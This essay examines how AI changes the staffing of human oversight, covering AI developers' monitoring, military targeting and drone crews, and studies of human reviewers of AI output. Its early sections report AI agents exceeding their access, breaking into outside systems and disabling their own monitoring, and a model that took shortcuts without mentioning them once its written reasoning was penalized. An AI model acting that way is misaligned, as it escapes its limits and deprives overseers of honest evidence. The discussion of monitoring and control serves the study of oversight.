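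The staffing objection seems right for other developers as well as Anthropic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR also investigated OpenAI's July incident. These developers are therefore sending their hardest questions to one small group of experts, who could become overloaded much as Garicano's experts do.

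*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a problem that more evaluators wouldn't solve. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, so an auditor has no agreed standard to check a company against. METR has to rely on judgment because it cannot compare a predicted rate of catastrophe with a real one, as a bank's validators eventually can with defaults. Cotra proposes that companies publish more of their evidence, so that many researchers could dispute it instead of six.

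### What changed after OpenAI's incidents

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also gained unauthorized access to the internet and to parts of OpenAI's research network. By mid-October, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). One agent had breached an Australian government health portal in June. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two more recent cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them.

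OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes part of the July incident to gaps in oversight. The company's monitors read models' written reasoning and covered most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests in which the incident took place. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

An internal team had also noticed some of the agents' unauthorized activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not see its significance. In Galbraith's terms, the hierarchy did not carry the exception to those who could act, a problem that more monitoring alone would not have fixed.

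OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in trial-and-error training or evaluations. For its more capable Astra models, the requirement covers all other tool use too. Serious alerts page researchers and security engineers, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. New rules also specify which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

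The 30-minute rule is the most important of these for control because it makes stopping the default. An unresolved alert is now enough to require a pause, whereas before somebody had to connect several warning signs and decide to intervene. The rule only works if responders follow it even when a pause would delay an expensive training run. OpenAI has shown some willingness to accept delays. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold in late August, and Zvi Mowshowitz credits the company with pausing another internal deployment to build new safeguards.

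The new monitoring depends on models writing down what they intend to do. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalized a model for discussing shortcuts in its written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone therefore has to check that training has not made the written reasoning less reliable as evidence. An automated monitor can't easily do this alone, because a model that has stopped mentioning its shortcuts may look like one that has stopped taking them.

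### Lasting jobs or automated oversight?

These events support two forecasts. In the first, each serious incident creates permanent human roles, as accidents in other industries often have. AI developers now need people to answer alerts, approve restarts, write risk reports and work with outside evaluators. Some of these roles require a minimum number of staff. For example, a company needs about ten people working 40-hour weeks, allowing for holidays, to keep one researcher and one security engineer on duty at all times. As long as alerts stay rare, that number is the same whether the company runs a thousand agents or a million.

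The other forecast is that developers will automate most oversight, so the number of human overseers per agent will keep falling. Anthropic's search for further incidents shows why. A simple scan selected 9.2 million of roughly 481 million records, and Claude reviewed those. At five minutes per record, human review would have taken more than 400 people a full year. At this scale, the practical alternative to using a model is usually to review a small sample or nothing at all.

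OpenAI's plans support the second forecast. The company describes paging staff as a short-term measure and "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" as the end goal. It also moved staff to security and alignment after the incident, but they could move back, and Galbraith's theory suggests that some will once the new procedures work.

Even with automatic shutdown, someone has to find out why the monitor stopped a session and decide whether to restart it. The amount of work depends mainly on how often the monitor stops sessions. Suppose a developer's agents complete ten million sessions a month, and the monitor stops one in 10,000. If each of the 1,000 stoppages takes three hours to investigate, the work takes 3,000 hours a month, or about 20 full-time staff. If the number of sessions grew tenfold and the monitor stopped only one in 100,000, the developer would still need 20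 people, but each would be responsible for ten times as many sessions.

Both forecasts can therefore be right. The total number of overseers probably rose in 2026, since developers added duties and outside evaluators, while the number per agent probably fell. People's work has shifted from reading toward making decisions. The first forecast would be wrong if developers let models approve restarts and write risk reports with no one accountable for the result. Anthropic's policy, at least, still reserves such decisions for named executives. How well those people can judge what the monitors show them is a separate problem.

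Staffing data could test these estimates, but the six METR employees at Anthropic are too few to reveal a trend, and OpenAI's account of its new procedures omits how many people answer alerts. A useful record would compare the same company before and after the July incident. It would include how many people worked on monitoring, alert response and risk reports, counting contractors and staff on temporary transfer. It would also include the number of agent sessions, the alerts per million sessions, the minutes people spent on each alert, and how often they stopped something.

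Counting staff alone would miss a growing part of the oversight effort. OpenAI is using significantly more computing power to read its models' reasoning, which is oversight that adds no staff. Planting errors, as with the insurer's files, would show how many cases of misbehaviour the monitors catch and how many of the remaining cases human reviewers catch.

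## Military cases: drones, targeting and headquarters staff

Armed forces, like AI developers, use software to search more data than their staff could read. But military mistakes can kill people, and an enemy is trying to cause those mistakes. The best-known military staffing figures seem to contradict each other. The US Air Force has needed about 170 people to keep one uncrewed aircraft on patrol, while a US Army targeting cell of about 20 people reportedly matched a cell of 2,000 people.

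### Why war might need more people

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) applies the economics of prediction and judgment to armed forces. An organization can automate a decision if it has plenty of relevant data and can say in advance what each outcome is worth. Armies often meet neither condition, because the enemy hides, lies and changes tactics, which makes data scarce and unreliable, and because governments, allies and commanders disagree about which aims justify killing people. The paper sorts military tasks by these two conditions.

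| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Defined judgment | Automation advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation risk, as in targeting errors |
| Difficult judgment | Human-machine teaming, as in intelligence and planning | Human advantage, as in strategy and command |

An army that knows how fast its trucks wear out and wants to keep them all running can let software order the spare parts. A weapon with a clear objective to destroy enemy vehicles, but poor data for identifying them, may fire on civilians or its own side. Intelligence staff have plenty of data, but it may become irrelevant when the mission changes, so they have to put a lot of effort into guiding an AI system and auditing its results.

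Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to fully automate many tasks that have plentiful data and clear goals, most likely in logistics and administration. In most other military work, they expect people to remain and their judgments to become harder. They base this partly on history. Machines first took over movement and firepower, then the collection of data, and each change created work elsewhere. Guided weapons, for example, let smaller forces attack precise targets, but somebody had to find the targets and coordinate the attacks. Headquarters grew and their staff became better educated.

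Goldfarb and Lindsay think AI will continue this trend because faster operations bring more units, agencies and allies into contact, each with its own priorities. More people can then influence or block each decision. However, a liaison officer who settles a dispute between two allies adds to the headquarters staff without checking anyone's work. If they are right, AI will increase complexity in general, but it will increase oversight mainly where people have to audit AI systems.

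Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) conclude in *Prediction and Judgment* that AI makes people more important in war. This does not establish that the total number of staff will grow, because a task can become more important while fewer people do it. Their own theory allows for this, since a commander who writes a judgment into a rule needs fewer people to judge individual cases.

Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that commercial AI depends on institutions that war lacks. An online shop's system can learn from millions of similar orders, and courts enforce the contracts behind them. Wars are rare, and few rules bind both sides. An army that wants AI to work therefore has to make its own procedures more uniform, which Lindsay expects to cause "unmanageable administrative complexity". Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, also argues that easier prediction tends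 to make military institutions more complex. Much of the added administrative work, such as agreeing on data formats, happens before an AI system produces any output, so counting only the people who check its output would leave that work out.

### What newer models change

In 2020, Goldfarb and Lindsay mainly described systems that learned to predict one kind of thing from many examples. Current models can summarize a report from a war that was not in their training data, so the shortage of data limits reading and planning less than it did. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expected junior soldiers to need the skills of a "talented hacker" to reprogram systems in the field. Models can now do much of that programming, although somebody still has to notice that a system is failing.

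*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites an official's figures for how Maven Smart System, the US military's AI targeting software, increased the number of targets the military could process in a day. Computer vision raised the number from fewer than 100 to 1,000. Adding Anthropic's model Claude, which streamlined operators' work, raised it to 5,000. The second increase came from simplifying the steps between people, which fits poorly with the prediction that AI makes coordination harder.

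Their point about the enemy has held up better. According to Steckler, US Marines once evaded an AI surveillance camera by disguising themselves as trees or hiding in cardboard boxes. In Ukraine, both sides use inflatable decoys, fake bunkers and cloaks that mask body heat. China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an opponent's data. A better model may recognize a soldier in a box, but the enemy can then try a different deception.

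People also still have to settle contested judgments. A model can set out the arguments for and against bombing a bridge that civilians use, but a government and its allies have to agree on which ones they accept.

In the war in Iran, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says this was ten times what had been possible before. Lindsay's 2023 joke that war at machine speed was ten years away and always would be now looks dated. But Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, writes that the bombing struggled to produce favourable strategic results. This fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's expectation that faster operations need not make wars more decisive, although one war is little evidence.

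### The crew behind an uncrewed aircraft

A combat air patrol keeps an aircraft over an area around the clock. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reported in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that it was not uncommon for one patrol to need 170 people. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gives the same figure for the Predator and Reaper, the Air Force's main armed drones. It also quotes an Air Force spokesman who put the number for the larger Global Hawk at about 260, including some 160 imagery analysts.

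The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists by task the people and equipment needed for 24 hours. The table gives the total number of people in each job across all sites.

| Job | People |
|---|---|
| Maintenance | 77 |
| Leadership | 39 |
| Video analysis | 30 |
| Weapons tactics | 16 |
| Pilots | 14 |
| Sensor operators | 14 |
| Signals intelligence | 12 |
| Mission coordinators | 10 |
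| Total | 212 |

The total is higher than the official figure, possibly because it includes more of the support staff. Only 14 of the 212 are pilots, so an aircraft that flew itself would still need most of this crew.

Taking the pilot out of the aircraft moved the job to the ground and allowed much longer flights. AVweb's *Unmanned Aircraft Need Too Many People Says Air Force Commander* puts the Reaper's endurance at 32 hours, far longer than one crew can work, so pilots and sensor operators work in shifts. A separate crew near the runway handles takeoffs and landings. The Defense Science Board estimated that automating those two tasks could save 30% of the Predator's operating costs.

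The aircraft's designers had given little thought to which of the crew's tasks a computer could do. In a passage quoted by Time, the board said that developers had built these drones as remotely operated demonstrators before the military rushed them to war. The board believed one operator could eventually manage several aircraft, with people still supervising and deciding when to release weapons.

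The drones also produced more video than the existing staff could watch, the kind of overload Galbraith had warned about. The military responded by hiring more analysts. The Predator's data required 30% more of them, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot.

The Defense Science Board says planners had expected to run 20 patrols, but commanders came to want 85. At 170 people per patrol, that increased the staff needed from 3,400 to 14,450. Clausen, in *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities*, reports that the Air Force was flying 60 patrols a day, with staff from more than 30 career fields. At the same ratio, that would be about 10,200 people.

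Most of these people have no oversight role. Mechanics repair aircraft, and an analyst who watches video is doing the work itself, like the insurer's claims handlers. There is one person in leadership, out of 39, for every 4.4 other staff, which would be a narrow span of control, but some of the 39 may not direct anyone. Drone patrols are therefore good evidence that an uncrewed system can need a large crew, but weak evidence that automation adds oversight.

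AI could reduce some of this work. The Pentagon began Project Maven, the programme behind Maven Smart System, partly to process drone footage. But even if AI halved the number of video analysts, the patrol in the table would still need 197 people, because most of the others maintain, fly or manage the aircraft.

Small, cheap drones need far fewer people each. According to Steckler, every uncrewed system in Ukraine still needs at least one pilot, but AI-assisted navigation has raised the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. To get 100 drones to their targets, pilots have to launch about 670 at a 15% success rate, but only about 133 at 75%. Yet Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting. As at the tax-advice firm, each result took less work, but the organization wanted far more results.

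### Twenty people and two thousand

The strongest military evidence that AI reduces staff comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

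Maven collects images from military and commercial satellites, and its algorithms highlight possible targets. Intelligence analysts review these and pass them to commanders, who decide which to attack. The software then sends the attack request to a firing unit, and analysts examine the damage afterwards. Without Maven, staff must collect, match and pass on much of the information by hand, which is slow and leaves room for error, so the software plausibly saves a great deal of labour.

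A saving of 99% is much less plausible, because the two numbers probably count different things. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) records that the whole air operations centre for the Iraq war had 1,966 staff on March 21, 2003, up from 672 before the war. Probasco's figure of 2,000 is so close to this that it probably refers to the entire centre, although she gives no source. Besides finding urgent targets, the centre planned an air campaign of 41,404 sorties in 30 days and managed about 1,200 airspace restrictions a day.

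The cell that dealt with urgent targets was much smaller. In *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, Orban describes it as a 25-person team within the centre, which may mean 25 people per shift.

| Comparison | Iraq, 2003 | Maven exercises | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probasco's figures | More than 2,000 | About 20 | 100 to 1 |
| The two cells, if 25 was the whole team | 25 | About 20 | 1.25 to 1 |
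| The two cells, if 25 was one of two shifts | 50 | About 20 | 2.5 to 1 |

The lower ratios may be too low. The Iraq cell had to work with other planners at the centre before any attack went ahead, so some of those planners' time should be counted too.

The figure of 20 also excludes contractor staff. At least 21 software companies, and possibly as many as 70, contributed to Maven, and their engineers worked beside soldiers during exercises and on deployments abroad. One contractor, the MORSE Corporation, tested the system continuously, a form of oversight that the Army's count omits. Leaving out all of these people overstates the saving, although counting all of them as part of the cell would be unfair because some served many units.

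Nobody outside the programme can check what "matched the performance" means, because Maven is in operational use and Probasco does not publish the details. The corps also achieved its result in exercises with practice targets. Maven has since supported a very large number of real strikes in the war in Iran, but the published figures for that war give the number of targets, not the number of staff.

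Maven is still a serious counterexample to the claim that AI adds staff. Even if the two cells were nearly the same size, the newer one could probably handle many more targets. Goldfarb and Lindsay used targeting errors to illustrate the danger of automating without good data. Direct access to satellite images has made such data less scarce, at least for targets visible to satellites.

The software also kept the existing layers of oversight, because it sends each request through the chain of command for approval. Soldiers checked the algorithms too. When they noticed that changing weather had made one less accurate, they had the developers improve it. Operators sometimes switched off algorithms whose accuracy had fallen.

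People may spend less time on each target. Army leaders hope to use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to attack and which to dismiss. If 20 people split those decisions equally and worked alone, they would have 72 seconds for each one. If a second person from the group confirmed every decision, each of the two would have 36 seconds.

In Iraq, by comparison, the air force carried out 842 missions against urgent or moving targets in 30 days, or about 28 a day. If the 25-person cell handled them all and each member worked 12 hours a day, it had more than ten hours of staff time per mission. The comparison is approximate, since the cell also considered targets that were never attacked, and dismissing a target may take much less time than planning a strike. But the difference is so large that a commander who met the Army's goal with a similar number of people could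 not give each target the same scrutiny.

### More staff and less scrutiny

According to reports from Israel, the country's military added staff to produce targets but spent very little time checking some of them. In 2019 it set up a targets division, which combined hundreds of soldiers with AI tools. *A mass assassination factory* (2023), Yuval Abraham's investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, cites an interview with Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff. Kochavi said the military had previously produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but the new system produced 100 a day during the fighting in 2021.

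That is 730 times the earlier rate. Even if the new division had 50 times as many people as previously did the work, staff time per target would have fallen by about 93%. As at the insurer, each case would have received less scrutiny even though total staff had grown.

Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), drawing on interviews with intelligence officers, reports that an AI system called Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the war that began in October 2023. The officers said reviewers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

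The Israeli military denied that it used an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Both accounts are hard to verify, because the officers spoke anonymously and the military has an obvious interest in defending its conduct. Both could also be partly true, since an order to examine every target does not set how long each examination takes. Records of the time analysts spent on each target and how many they rejected would be much better evidence than either statement.

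Steckler reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 175 children and teachers. That strike was under formal investigation in August 2026, and Steckler does not say that AI selected the target. Without knowing how many people reviewed each day's targets, outsiders cannot tell whether the faster pace came from better software, more staff or shorter checks.

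### Reviewing weapons and approving strikes

US policy treats autonomous weapons differently from software that recommends targets to people. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve every shot, and Steckler considers its wording deliberately loose.

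The January 2023 version also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. Like validation at a bank, this adds oversight without reviewing individual decisions, so one review can cover thousands of later strikes. Some weapons are exempt, including certain human-supervised defences against incoming missiles. A system such as Maven would not normally need the review, because people select the targets. Senior officials may therefore scrutinise a weapon that fires by itself more closely than software that suggests 5,000 targets a day, which the ordinary chain of command oversees.

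The Trump administration kept the directive but required an update by September 2026, according to Steckler, so the details of the senior review may have changed. Other policies push towards fewer checks. The department's January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force and for removing internal barriers to adoption. Officials have also abolished the system that set formal requirements for new weapons, and given single executives duties that were once divided between several offices. These changes remove stages of approval but leave each executive with more to check.

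The clearest reduction was at the Pentagon's testing office, where a May 2025 memorandum cut staff by nearly 74% and the budget by 80%. Oversight there shrank as the military's use of AI grew, which is the opposite of what the claim about added oversight predicts. The armed services and contractors also test weapons, so total testing may have fallen less. But the cut came eight months before the AI strategy, and Steckler does not suggest that AI had taken over the testers' work. The cut is more consistent with Child's argument that powerful people choose an organization's structure than with an explanation based on the need for information.

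Companies that supply AI can also restrict its use. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed contracts without the restrictions Anthropic had demanded. A contract that ruled out a particular use would increase control over how the AI is used without adding reviewers, if the company could detect violations.

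The Pentagon is creating at least one new headquarters. In December 2026, DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* described plans to unite the military's drone efforts under one command. A November 30 memo set a goal for the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027. Goldfarb and Lindsay might see this as the kind of organizational growth they predicted, while Galbraith might see it as an attempt to coordinate services that had been developing drones separately.

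Either way, the new command will mainly add line management, unless officials also have it test or approve weapons. It may not add many staff, since the services could transfer people who already work on drones. A fair count would subtract the posts the services give up from the posts the command creates.

### What slows adoption

Steckler identifies eight barriers to the spread of AI in the US military, and human approval is only one of them. The others are technical limits, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, manufacturing, testing, and the difficulty of fitting new systems into existing units. Steckler expects human approval to slow armed systems most, because commanders must still follow the rules of engagement and the laws of war.

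How long approval takes depends heavily on those rules. Pilots told Steckler they waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, but up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Communications and surveillance had improved in the meantime, so technology is unlikely to explain the longer wait. Scrutiny of a strike can therefore rise or fall greatly without any change in the software.

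A new system can also add supervisory work for people who have no time for it. In 2006, the Army paired Apache helicopters with drones in Iraq, and the brigade's former commander said that the mission success rate rose from 80% to as much as 95%. A later programme paired Apaches with the older Shadow drone, which took longer to launch and could not fly in some weather that the helicopters could. Apache crews were already busy and had to take their attention off their own sensors to deal with the drone's technical problems. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed, but the Army continued the programme until 2025.

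The problem here was that the Army had added the drone to the organization without giving anyone enough time to work with it, not that there were too few posts for supervisors. A staffing chart would show a helicopter squadron with an added drone and no added oversight, even though its pilots now had another machine to watch.

Testing can speed up adoption as well as delay it. During fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces in 2024, the captain of a US warship postponed an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using the system in combat. Better testing and training might have persuaded the captain to install it. Steckler therefore wants the Pentagon to modernize testing and human oversight rather than eliminate them, and to reduce obstacles elsewhere in the process.

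A military fighting for national survival would accept less testing before deployment. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system, and it has since done so in as little as two weeks. One soldier told Steckler that if a system goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". In Galbraith's terms, Ukraine accepts slack by tolerating failures among cheap drones that a person still controls. Soldiers notice quickly when such a drone misses or crashes, and they can replace it. They may take much longer to notice that targeting software has listed a school as a military building, and by then they can't undo the strike.

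## Who controls the outcome: reviewers, rules and the authority to stop

People can control an AI system at four points. They can set its goals and thresholds in advance, approve or reject each output, settle the exceptions it refers to them, or check its results afterwards with the authority to stop the system. Organizations tend to describe all of these as keeping a human in control, but each requires different information, time and power.

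The people who set the hypothetical insurer's fraud threshold need to know how often the system would be wrong at each setting and the consequences of each kind of mistake. They can take weeks to decide. They also need enough authority to stop a manager with a savings target from quietly changing the threshold later.

Reviewers of individual cases work under much more time pressure. A handler who confirms refusals needs evidence about the claim that is independent of the system's summary, and enough time to read it. The handler must also be able to disagree with the system without falling behind on a quota of closed files.

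Handlers who settle exceptions may need facts that nobody has collected yet, such as the date a house changed hands, so they need time to investigate and authority to depart from the usual rule. They control only the cases they receive, so they can't correct a claim that the system settles wrongly and never refers to them.

An auditor needs a sample drawn from all the claims, including those the system settled alone, and a record of what happened afterwards. How fast the auditor must work depends on whether the firm can undo a mistake, and this is where the power to stop the system matters most. OpenAI's responders must pause a suspicious run unless they can clear the alert within 30 minutes, while METR's evaluators at Anthropic can publish a warning but can't halt anything.

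### Professionals who reviewed hiring and lending advice

Researchers have studied per-case review far more than the other three. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) describe a large experiment on it by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers first had 528 people play applicants. Some of their results came from adding up numbers for five minutes, and others from a game in which they could repay money someone had lent them. The researchers trained AI models to predict these results. A "generic" model used gender and nationality among its inputs, and a "fair" one left both out.

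Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. A third decided alone, a third saw the fair model's grades and a third saw the generic model's grades. The researchers told those who saw grades which kind of model had produced them, and paid participants according to how well one of their chosen applicants had worked or repaid a loan.

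The professionals followed the discriminatory advice as readily as the fair advice. Those who decided without AI advice somewhat favoured women. Those advised by the fair model showed no such preference, and those advised by the generic model, which favoured men, discriminated against women. The fair model did not reduce bias over nationality.

The professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They overrode it partly to suit their own preferences, and their overrides did not remove its bias. Most would have earned more by following either model completely.

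The experiment paid people for picking productive applicants and did not ask them to look for discrimination, which limits what it shows about oversight. But many real recruiters work under similar incentives. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, interviewees said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That is a fair reading if oversight means letting people disagree with the system without giving them a standard for when to do so.

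### Assistance that hides the AI's mistakes

AI can raise a reviewer's average accuracy while making the reviewer worse at catching the AI's errors. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model had lied. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

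People working alone answered 62.5% of questions correctly and Anthropic's model Sonnet answered 65.3% correctly, but they made different mistakes. Out of every 1,000 questions, Sonnet got about 347 wrong, and people working alone got 127 of those right. When people first saw three candidate answers from Sonnet with short reasons, they got only about 71 of those 347 questions right. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they did better on the questions Sonnet had answered correctly. A second kind of assistance, in which Google's Gemini split the task into parts and filled in most of the answers, had a similar effect.

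Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so something other than the assistance may explain part of the drop. They also chose tasks that are hard for AI models. A claims system that errs once in a hundred cases would give reviewers far less practice at spotting mistakes.

Evidence that looks convincing can make the problem worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them an AI answer with cited sources and let them change their answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their own errors but abandoned 23 correct answers.

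Most of those 23 reversals happened when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong answer. Physicians who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. The numbers are small, and the wrong answers with plausible citations may also have been more tempting. But the difference is large enough to matter, because the tool's citations are supposed to make its answers easier to check.

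Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

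The format of the advice also affects how often reviewers follow it when it is wrong. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who saw a ranked list of possible diagnoses followed a wrong first choice 80% of the time when its explanation was also wrong, compared with 31% for physicians who saw a standard answer.

### Reviews that improved decisions

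Courts in Los Angeles receive as many as 30,000 requests a year for judgment against people who haven't responded to a debt claim. Staff attorneys have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it.

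The researchers then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. For each requirement, the assistant recommended an answer and quoted the passage in the case file that supported it. The assisted students were about 5 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster. They made 62% fewer errors when checking the balance the debtor owed. They caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations but relied on some.

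These citations worked better than the physicians' did, probably because students could confirm an answer by reading the cited page. If the assistant says the last payment was on December 4, a student can open the page and see the date. A dermatology textbook can accurately describe a rash that the patient doesn't have, so the physician still has to judge whether the passage applies. Worledge and colleagues suggest using assistants where people can verify an answer faster than they can find it. The students also had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, more than twice as long as court staff have.

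Cardiologists have done well as reviewers too. In a randomized trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, they reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of an AI system's responses. They usually identified these when they oversaw the system, and together the cardiologists and the system made fewer errors overall.

Another way to protect reviewers' judgment is to hide the AI's answer from them. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an AI decide separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Using more than 41,000 human decisions from ten existing datasets, they calculated that the procedure would have beaten ordinary AI advice in all ten, by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

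The gain came from accepting correct AI answers more often. People who had already decided adopted correct advice that contradicted them in only 34% of cases, while the tie-breaker sided with a correct AI in 71%. The procedure was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong, but it was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. On those figures, the advantage disappears if mistakes on the cases the AI gets wrong are about three times as harmful as other mistakes. The procedure also takes between 122 and 149 human decisions per 100 cases, so it suits a hospital better than an insurer with a million small claims.

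A person reviewing an AI's output can do better than a person working alone and still do no better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomized trial in which AI improved clinicians' diagnoses, but the clinicians and AI together did not reliably beat the AI alone. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) offers a possible explanation. If a handler and an AI system read the same file, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate witnesses. A handler who overlooks this counts the same evidence twice. In the paper's model, a more capable AI can then make the pair less accurate.

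### Bainbridge, Green and Elish

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew on research into industrial control rooms. Engineers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator. Those tasks are often the hardest, and the operator is less prepared for them because skills fade without practice. Operators who once ran the plant by hand can rely on old knowledge for a while, but their successors never acquire it.

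Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cited research showing that people can't watch for rare events for much more than half an hour. The job is also contradictory, because a company installs a machine that outperforms the operator for that very reason, then asks the operator to judge whether it is performing well. The insurer's handlers are in a similar position, since they receive only the hardest claims and new recruits won't have first settled many routine ones, such as stolen bicycles.

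In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green used similar evidence to argue that the 41 policies he examined have two faults. People generally can't do the checking that the policies expect of them, and the promise of this checking makes it easier for a government to adopt an algorithm that it shouldn't use at all. The second fault is more serious, because without a human reviewer, officials would at least have to defend the algorithm. Green and Yiling Chen had tested the first point in a 2019 experiment. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), they found that a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and that under some conditions it widened racial disparities.

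In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She discussed the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Operators and pilots took much of the blame for these failures, which also involved the design of their controls. If the insurer wrongly refuses a claim, the file will show the name of the handler who confirmed the refusal, but probably not who set the threshold or allowed ten minutes for the check.

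The three arguments support different conclusions. Bainbridge mainly argues for better design and more practice. Elish's argument is about responsibility, and would hold even if reviewers caught most errors. Only Green's argument implies that a government should sometimes do without the system.

### Replies to the critics

The Los Angeles experiment shows that people can review AI output if the question is factual, the evidence is one click away and they have time. Designers can also make disagreement easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort. If an insurer's handler can accept the AI's refusal of a claim with one click but must write a paragraph to overturn it, the form favours accepting the refusal.

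Sampling addresses Bainbridge's concern more directly. Suppose the insurer sends its handlers a random 1% of the 1,080,000 claims that the system settles alone, without showing them the system's answers. At the old pace of 1,500 claims a year each, about seven handlers could decide those 10,800 claims, whereas deciding all 1,080,000 again would take 720. The handlers would keep their skills, and the insurer could compare their answers with the system's. If 1% of the system's decisions were wrong, the sample would contain about 108 errors, enough for the insurer to notice if the error rate doubled.

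Sampling can't protect customers whose claims aren't in the sample, and it is a poor way to find rare disasters. If the system made a ruinous mistake in one of every 100,000 settled claims, the sample would have only about a 10% chance of including any of those mistakes. For that reason, hospitals and armies can't rely on sampling alone.

Green proposed replacing trust in individual reviewers with institutional review. A government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The plan would then need public review and approval before the agency went ahead. Gaudeul and colleagues also recommend looking beyond individual reviewers, by monitoring outcomes and checking overrides for bias. Accepting these proposals means conceding much of the critics' case, since they move responsibility from the reviewer to the people who decide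 how the process works.

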